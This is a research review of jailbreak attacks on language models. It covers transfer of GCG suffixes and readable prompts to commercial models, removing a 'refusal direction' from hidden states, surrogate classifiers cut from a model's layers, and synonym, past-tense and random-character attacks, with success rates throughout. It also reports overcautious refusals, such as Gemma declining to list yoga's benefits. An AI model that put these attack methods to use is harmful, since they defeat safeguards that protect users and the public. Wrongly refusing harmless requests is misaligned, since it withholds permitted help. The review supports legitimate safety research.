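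OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted the triggers even though it had no preference training for safety. Its system message may have contributed. The researchers gave OpenChat, Llama 2 and Starling a message that told them to avoid harmful content, while the messages for Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT asked only for qualities such as helpfulness and politeness. This difference can't explain all the results, because Gemma resisted the triggers without any system message, and DistilLlama2 was vulnerable even though its training had included the same safety message.

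### Strong prompts and similar models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for properties that predict when jailbreaks transfer. They made 10,329 prompts by applying 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests. Most techniques reword, encode or frame a request, but the set also includes GCG suffixes. They sampled ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and scored every response from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT judge.

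If $J(r_j)$ is the score of answer $j$ to prompt $p$, the prompt's strength and success on a model $M$ are

$$\mu(p, M) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} J(r_j), \qquad \delta(p, M) = \max_{j} J(r_j).$$

A prompt that produces one answer with a score of 0.9 and nine refusals has a success of 0.9 but a strength of 0.09. This difference matters in practice because, for nearly one prompt in five, the scores of the ten answers ranged from 0 to 1.

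To compare two models, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded the list of numbers that each model computes at the last token of a prompt, four fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they then found the 100 other prompts whose lists were closest. Two models are similar if they place the same prompts near each other. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of all such links in models $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

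$$\frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

If the models share 60 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. The measure compares only neighbours, so it works for models whose internal lists have different lengths. Because the prompts are harmless, the similarity should depend little on how each model refuses.

The researchers then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). They calculated the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than a prompt that failed, which would be 50% if strength had no predictive value. Strength predicted success better when the models were more similar. It never predicted poorly for very similar models, but it predicted well for some dissimilar ones, so high similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for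 good prediction.

The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence that the relationship strengthens with size. A prompt's strength can also predict its success very well even when the transfer rate is low, for example if only the strongest few prompts work on a target.

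### Copying a model from its harmless answers

Angell and colleagues next tried to make models more similar. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and gave the teacher no harmful requests. They also trained the student on 5,120 of its own earlier refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. Each of the three pairs used models from different families, such as Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student.

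For that pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12, and most of the change came early in training. Copying within a family had almost no effect, perhaps because models in the same family were already about as similar as this kind of training can make them.

To measure transfer, the researchers selected the prompts that worked well on the student and averaged their success on the teacher. This average rose during training for all three pairs. The prompt collection and the teacher stayed fixed and only the selection changed, so success on the student had become a better predictor of success on the teacher.

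In a second experiment, Angell and colleagues tested whether the student also helped to create better attacks. They ran GCG, with a modified target text, on each student before and after the imitation training. In all three pairs, the suffixes made after training transferred better to the teacher. This supports Zou and colleagues' explanation for GPT-3.5, because it shows that training one model on another's harmless answers can make it a better surrogate for that model. Angell and colleagues tested only three pairs, with one training setup and one kind of new attack.

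A model trained to imitate the target isn't always a useful surrogate. Meade and colleagues took triggers from 21 source models, including DistilLlama2, which was trained on Llama2-7B-Chat's answers. Even the best of those sources achieved almost no transfer to Llama2-7B-Chat. That target may have been too resistant. The tests also differed, since Meade and colleagues took one answer per prompt, always using the most likely tokens, while Angell and colleagues counted the best of ten.

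Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found three properties that correlate with whether a suffix transfers. All three are defined in relation to the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal numbers associated with refusing. The first is how strongly the request activates this direction before the attacker adds a suffix. The second is how far the suffix pushes the model away from this direction, and the third is how much the suffix changes the internal numbers in directions unrelated to refusal. The first property depends on the request and not on the suffix, which may help explain why the same suffix works for some requests and fails for others.

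### From a released model to its fine-tuned versions

Companies often train an open chat model further for their own purposes. The new version may be private, but an attacker can still download the original. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Zhe and colleagues (2025) studied how well attacks transfer from the original, or parent, to such versions. They call the parent "pretrained", although it is already a chat model that refuses harmful requests. They trained five versions of each parent on different data, such as general instructions, programming tasks or school mathematics.

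The table compares GCG run on the parent with GCG run directly on the fine-tuned version, for 100 harmful requests, with rates averaged over the five versions. A prompt from the parent counted as a success only if it worked on both the parent and the fine-tuned version, according to a judge model.

| Parent | GCG on the fine-tuned version | GCG on the parent, then transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 47.4% | 24.4% |
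| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 29.6% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8% | 17.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0% | 24.4% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2% | 39.6% |

An attacker with access only to the parent model did 32% to 56% as well as one with full access to the private version trained from it. In a separate comparison, prompts developed on a model's parent transferred to it better than prompts developed on unrelated models. This fits the explanation that attacks transfer better between similar models, since further training usually leaves a model much closer to its parent than to unrelated models.

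Tan, Zhe and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts would transfer by looking only at the parent. For each layer, they recorded the parent's internal numbers $h(x)$ for an adversarial prompt $x$ and trained a linear classifier, which predicts transfer if

$$w \cdot h(x) + b > 0,$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training. They trained it on results from all but one of the fine-tuned versions and tested it on the one left out. For versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, accuracy rose with depth and settled at around 75% or higher from about the 15th layer. It stayed there even when the left-out version had learned mathematics and the others had learned to follow more general instructions.

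An accuracy of 75% is less impressive if most prompts fail to transfer. In the table, prompts from Llama-2-7B-Chat transferred 24.4% of the time, so a classifier that always predicted failure would be right about 76% of the time on the same mix of cases. The mix in the prediction experiment was probably more even, because otherwise the early-layer classifiers could have reached 75% by always predicting failure. The increase in accuracy with depth is therefore better evidence than the 75% itself that the parent's deeper layers contain information about transfer.

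### Suffixes and readable prompts on frontier models

By 2026, the best results on commercial models came from human-readable prompts. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, using harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Their own attack uses an open Vicuna model to add readable text to a request. PAIR, an older attack, has a language model rewrite the request in response to the target's answers, as TAP does.

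| Attack | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 16.3% | 0% |
| Transferred GCG suffixes | 31.3% | 0% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 4.3% | 0% |
| Persuasive rewording | 16.0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 41.0% | 0% |
| TAP | 43.3% | 0% |
| Readable additions | 46.7% | 18.7% |

On GPT-4.1, the suffixes raised the success rate by 15 points over the request alone, and the readable additions raised it by 30. On GPT-5, the suffixes failed completely, and the GCG texts made on Qwen3-4B to hijack AI agents almost always failed too.

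Readability alone doesn't make a prompt transfer. Persuasive rewording is readable but did no better than the plain request, and the handwritten jailbreaks did worse. Lian and colleagues argue mathematically that keeping a prompt coherent guarantees transfer between models, but the rate on GPT-5 was 18.7%, so any such guarantee is weak in practice.

The GPT-5 figures also reflect a separate content filter in Microsoft's Azure service, through which Lian and colleagues accessed the model. They blame this filter for much of the low success rate, and they say it often stopped the model after it had begun to write a harmful answer. But according to the error message they reproduce, the prompt triggered the filter, so the message doesn't show that the model had begun to comply. The filter could also have blocked many of the GCG suffixes before GPT-5 processed them.

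Rodríguez Béjar, Cortés-Delgado and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *ContextualJailbreak*. They ran an evolutionary search on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write short invented conversations that lead up to a harmful request. They then sent 40 of the conversations unchanged to five commercial models. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 5, where 4 means nearly complete instructions and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow.

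| Target | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% |

These rates apply to unusually strong attacks, since all 40 had received the top rating on gpt-oss-120B. If strength predicts transfer, as Angell and colleagues found, typical attacks from the same search would transfer less often. gpt-oss-120B was also the judge, and the researchers didn't check its ratings against human ones. They didn't test suffixes either, so their results can't be compared directly with GCG's.

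The attack includes invented replies from the assistant, which an ordinary chat user can't insert but a developer can send through a company's programming interface. The attack was much less effective when Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues put the same text into a single user message. The share of answers rated 5 on four open models fell from 90% to 29% on average.

Transfer also depended on direction. Conversations made on gpt-oss-120B worked 72% of the time on the smaller gpt-oss-20B, but those made on gpt-oss-20B worked only 24% of the time on gpt-oss-120B. Angell and colleagues' similarity measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this gap. The larger model was harder to attack in general, so attacks that succeeded on it may have been more than strong enough for the smaller one.

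Similarity between models doesn't easily explain the commercial results either. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B both come from OpenAI, which might have helped the attacks, but they worked just as often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute the low success rates on the two Claude models to Anthropic's safety training. Claude Opus 4.7 plainly refused in 26 of the 40 conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 25, while none of the other three models did so in more than four. But the researchers could see only the final replies, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of any filters or hidden instructions around the models.

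## Refusal as a classification inside the model

Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Targeting Alignment* that alignment training embeds a safety classifier in the model. The model first classifies a request as acceptable or unacceptable, then writes an answer or a refusal to match. If so, a jailbreak may only need to change that early decision, by getting a harmful request classified as acceptable, much as an attack on a spam filter gets spam classified as legitimate mail. The proposal goes further than observing that answers can be divided into refusals and everything else, because it places the decision at a stage of the computation where researchers can look for it.

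### Reading the decision from hidden states

A language model passes its input through a series of layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Each layer replaces a token's list of numbers with a new list, called its hidden state. The model computes the first word of its answer from the hidden state of the last input token, so that hidden state matters most here.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues collected these hidden states for safe and unsafe requests and measured how far the two groups lay apart. For each request, let $d_{\text{own}}$ be its average distance to the other requests in its group and $d_{\text{other}}$ its average distance to those in the other group. Its silhouette score is

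$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{own}}}{\max(d_{\text{own}},\, d_{\text{other}})}.$$

Distances of 6 and 10 give a score of 0.4. By convention, an average above 0.25 indicates weak separation and one above 0.5 indicates reasonable separation. In all four chat models the researchers examined, the average peaked partway through the layers and then declined. They suggest that the later layers partly obscure the distinction by adding information for other tasks.

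In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained weak classifiers on the hidden states of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The classifiers could tell malicious requests from normal ones using hidden states from the early layers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn this distinction during pre-training, and that alignment training only connects it to refusal, through the middle layers.

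If a classifier succeeds on a model's hidden states, they contain the information it detects, but the model may not use that information. Hidden states presumably also encode whether a request ends in a question mark, which need not affect refusals. A stronger test is to change the hidden states and see whether the refusals change too.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran this test on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states $h(x)$ over 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

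$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmful}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmless}} h(x).$$

They did this at every layer, for each template token after the instruction, and kept the difference that controlled refusal best. If $\hat{r}$ is that difference scaled to length 1, the following operation removes it from a hidden state:

$$h' = h - (\hat{r}\cdot h)\,\hat{r}.$$

In two dimensions, with $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$, the hidden state $(4, 3)$ becomes $(0, 3)$.

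Removing the direction throughout the network made the models refuse far fewer harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the drop in refusals doesn't seem to come from general damage to the model.

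Removing the direction did not stop all refusals, however. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench's requests when it had no system message, but only 22.6% when it had its usual one, which contains explicit safety guidelines. The system message made little difference for Qwen 7B, with rates of 74.8% without it and 79.2% with it.

Arditi and colleagues also tested how an adversarial suffix affects this direction. They added either an optimized suffix or random tokens of the same length to 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B had refused. The hidden states stayed strongly aligned with the refusal direction after the random tokens, but looked much like those of harmless instructions after the optimized suffix. The parts of the network that contributed most to the refusal direction had also shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix.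 These results are what one would expect if the suffix caused a misclassification, but they come from only one small model and one suffix.

Later studies suggest that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. *Minionese* (2026) reports that in 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction still marks the request as harmful.

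If so, "misclassification" is only partly the right word. The model may still represent the request as harmful after a successful attack, with the attacker having changed a later decision about whether to refuse. Zhou and colleagues similarly place the effect of jailbreaks between the model's early recognition of a harmful request and its refusal. The attacker gets an answer either way, but a defender who can read the model's hidden states might still detect the attack.

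Single words can also push a model towards refusing. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied eight recent open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They appended a word such as "bomb" to a prompt, compared the hidden states with those for a neutral word such as "garden", and averaged the differences over many prompts and words. Adding 1.5 times this average to the hidden states just before the answer raised refusal rates by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

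### A surrogate cut out of the target

If a safety classifier sits in the earlier layers, an attacker with access to the weights could cut it out and attack it separately. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 7B and Granite 3.1 8B, an IBM model. They kept the first $k$ layers of each model and added a small trained part, the head, which turns the last token's hidden state $h_k(x)$ into a probability of refusal:

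$$C_k(x) = \sigma\big(a \cdot h_k(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the weights $a$ and the constant $b$ are newly trained. The training labels were the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, because the surrogate had to copy the model. A separate classifier labelled each of the model's answers as a refusal or as compliance.

The requests came from two collections, each half safe and half unsafe. One was AdvBench, the harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues had used, with a harmless counterpart for each. The other was a sample from OR-Bench, which tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. The researchers measured agreement by the F1 score,

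$$F_1 = \frac{TP}{TP + \tfrac12(FP + FN)},$$

where $TP$ is the number of refusals the surrogate predicts correctly, $FP$ the number it predicts wrongly and $FN$ the number it misses. A surrogate that finds 80 of 100 refusals and predicts 20 that don't occur scores 0.8.

All four models had surrogates that scored above 0.8 with as little as 20% of the layers. Some of that agreement depended on the style of the training requests. Gemma's surrogate reached 0.9 with just over 20% of the layers when the test requests came from the same collection as the training requests, but needed about half the layers when they came from the other collection.

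The researchers then ran GCG on each complete model, using 20-token suffixes and targeting the usual affirmative prefix. They also ran it on safe requests to make the model refuse them.

| Model | Unsafe requests not refused, AdvBench | Unsafe requests not refused, OR-Bench | Safe requests refused, AdvBench | Safe requests refused, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 62% | 67% | 40% | 47% |
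| Granite 3.1 8B | 91% | 88% | 68% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22% | 12% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 88% | 88% | 85% |

Llama 2 was the hardest model to push towards compliance and the easiest to push towards refusal. It behaves like a spam filter with a low threshold, which lets little spam through but blocks a lot of ordinary mail. Even without an attack, it refused 208 of the 500 safe requests from OR-Bench.

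Suffixes that worked on a complete model usually worked on its surrogate too if the surrogate was large enough. Llama 2's surrogates with more than half of the layers misclassified over 95% of these attacks. For the other three models, the rate settled between 60% and 80% on AdvBench and above 80% on OR-Bench. Surrogates with fewer than half the layers were unreliable under attack. Many of these smaller surrogates had agreed well with the model on ordinary requests, so the 20% figure describes agreement only when there is no attack.

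In the other direction, the researchers attacked the surrogate and gave the resulting suffixes to the full model. GCG no longer needed an affirmative prefix, because it could directly lower the surrogate's probability of refusal. With a surrogate made from half of Llama 2, the suffixes worked on the full model 70% of the time, compared with 22% for attacking the full model directly. Each attack took about 350 seconds instead of 850 and used less than half the memory.

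The paper documents the large gain well only for Llama 2 and is less clear about the other models. According to one passage, three of the four models peaked above 70% at around 60% of the layers, but according to another, all four exceeded 70% with half the layers. Neither result would show an advantage for Granite or Qwen2.5, because the direct attack already succeeded on about nine in ten requests to those models.

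These experiments counted an attack as successful if the model didn't refuse. The researchers deliberately ignored whether the answer contained anything harmful, so an empty or irrelevant reply counted. This probably favoured the surrogate attack, which aimed at non-refusal itself, over the direct attack, which aimed at a particular opening to the reply. The direct attack also ran for only 250 steps, whereas Zou and colleagues had reached 56% on the same Llama 2 model with 500 steps and a stricter definition of success. The gap between 22% and 70% is therefore good evidence that attacking a classifier can overcome refusal, but it is a poor estimate of how much more harmful text the method would produce.

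The method also depends on the model refusing openly. It worked less well on Llama 3.1, Mistral and a model whose developers had removed dangerous knowledge instead of relying on refusals. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues note that some developers now train models to give a safe partial answer where older models would refuse, so there is no clear pair of labels to copy.

These attacks left the request intact and added arbitrary tokens. They show that the goal of attacks on classifiers, causing a wrong decision between two classes, carries over to refusal. So does the gradient-guided search that GCG took from HotFlip. They don't test whether replacing a few words of the request with synonyms would also stop the model from refusing.

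### Replacing one word

Zhang and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of single synonyms. In each prompt, they looked for the word that pushed the model most strongly towards refusing and replaced it with a milder word intended to mean the same. As a control, they replaced a word that had almost no such influence. Each model answered every version ten times. The table shows the results, as changes in percentage points, for harmless requests that most of the models tended to refuse.

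| Model | Refusal rate before | Fall after replacing the influential word | Fall after replacing the neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 33.1% | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 62.9% | 24.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 92.9% | 27.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.7% | 23.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.7% | 28.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 87.9% | 26.1 | 2.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48.1% | 20.4 | 3.3 |

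As with TextFooler, choosing which word to replace mattered most. Replacing the influential word with a random mild synonym lowered refusals by 4 to 24 points, and choosing the synonym by its measured influence lowered them by only another 2 to 8 points. Refusal rates tended to fall more when the replacement moved the hidden state further away from refusal.

Harmful requests were harder to alter because the influential word was usually the one that named the harm, and for a quarter of the requests that word had no milder synonym. Where the researchers could replace it, the refusal rate fell by 8 to 23 percentage points. The share of harmful answers rose by at most 4 points, so most of the requests that were no longer refused didn't get harmful answers.

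Here too, a replacement may not preserve the meaning of the text. Two language models that had not done the rewriting checked whether each altered prompt still made the same request. They accepted 58% and 71% of the replacements in harmful requests. Among the prompts that both accepted, the fall in refusals shrank to between 1 and 10 percentage points, while replacing a neutral word changed the rate by no more than 4. For the harmless requests in the table, the two models accepted only 33% and 53% of the replacements, but refusals still fell by 5 to 20 points among those that both accepted. A true synonym can therefore change a refusal, but much less often when the request is harmful. No human checked the meanings, and the study changed only one word or short phrase at a time, whereas TextFooler keeps replacing words until the label flips.

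### Longer synonym searches

In *MIST*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2025) come closest to a full synonym attack on refusal. They report that their attack, using up to 100 queries per request, drew answers judged harmful for 70% to 86% of requests on six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These rates are hard to interpret. The judge model saw only the answer, not the original request, so it could count a harmful answer to a different question as a success. The synonyms came from WordNet, so many probably fitted the wrong sense of the word, a problem Chiang and Lee had found earlier. In a simpler version of the attack, 12 to 18% of requests produced answers that avoided refusal phrases but weren't judged harmful. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to prompts that drifted from their original meaning. They compared their attack with five others, but not with repeating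 the unaltered request 100 times, even though Nguyen and colleagues had found that repetition alone can overcome a refusal.

The kind of feedback that guides an attack may also affect how well it works. *LatentBreak* (2025) found that word substitution was better at getting past refusals when guided by the model's hidden states than when guided by its output scores, as in BERT-Attack.

There is still no good test of TextFooler-style synonym attacks on refusal. Such a test would need people to confirm that each altered request kept its meaning, a judge that compared the answer with the original request, and a control that submitted the original request as many times as the altered versions.

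### Changing the tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used a language model to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 versions of each. A request counted as a success if any version got a harmful answer. The table shows how much the result depended on the model that judged the answers, and also includes questions about the future.

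| Model | Original request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama 3 judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
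| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

Repeated attempts account for only part of this, since a single past-tense version succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o. HarmBench's developers had trained R2D2 against GCG, but that training evidently gave it little protection against a change of tense. The attack did worse on topics such as harassment and disinformation, perhaps because those requests contain more words that signal harm in any tense.

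Asking how people once did something isn't quite the same as asking how to do it. A general historical answer may be harmless, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that o1-mini and o1-preview, two early OpenAI reasoning models, often gave answers of little use to an attacker. The rewriting model could also change other words, so the experiment tests light paraphrasing more than a single grammatical change.

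More training stopped the attack but made the model wrongly refuse more harmless requests, a tradeoff also seen in classifiers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense requests. When refusals made up 2% of the mixture, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and wrong refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack never succeeded, but the model wrongly refused 22% of the borderline requests.

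The separate filter models around a chatbot are also classifiers and have the same weaknesses as other classifiers. The filters around the o1 models blocked 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

### Random character changes over many tries

DeepWordBug chose which words to misspell by measuring their effect on the classifier. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) instead altered a request's letters, their order and their capitalization at random, for up to 10,000 attempts. They used 159 requests from HarmBench and checked by hand every answer the automatic judge had marked as harmful. An answer counted if it contained relevant harmful information, even if incomplete.

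GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 50% of the requests within 100 attempts and to 89% within 10,000. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 41% and 78%. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 50% after 10,000 attempts, and a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers reached 52%. When the requests were sent once and unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none.

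The success rate after $N$ attempts, $A(N)$, roughly followed the curve

$$-\ln A(N) = a N^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. GPT-4o's two results give a $b$ of about 0.39, which puts its success rate at about 75% after 1,000 attempts. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

Repetition alone would have produced some of these successes, so Hughes and colleagues sent the unaltered requests 500 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the same number of attempts, random alterations succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repetition did. The alterations still worked when the models always output the most likely token, although Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate then fell by 27.7 percentage points.

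The altered requests that succeeded were unreliable as adversarial examples. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again, the same requests produced harmful answers only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers also found no pattern linking successful alterations to the content of the request. The attack seems to work by drawing many different samples from a model that occasionally complies. It makes the same kind of edit as DeepWordBug but doesn't use DeepWordBug's search.

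*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) repeated the text experiment on Llama 3 8B with 5,000 altered versions of each of the 159 requests. HarmBench's automatic judge marked 26,946 of the 795,000 answers as successful jailbreaks, or 3.4%. This supports the finding that a single random alteration rarely works but thousands produce many successes. However, the total doesn't show how many of the 159 requests produced them, and even a small error rate in the judge would change it considerably.
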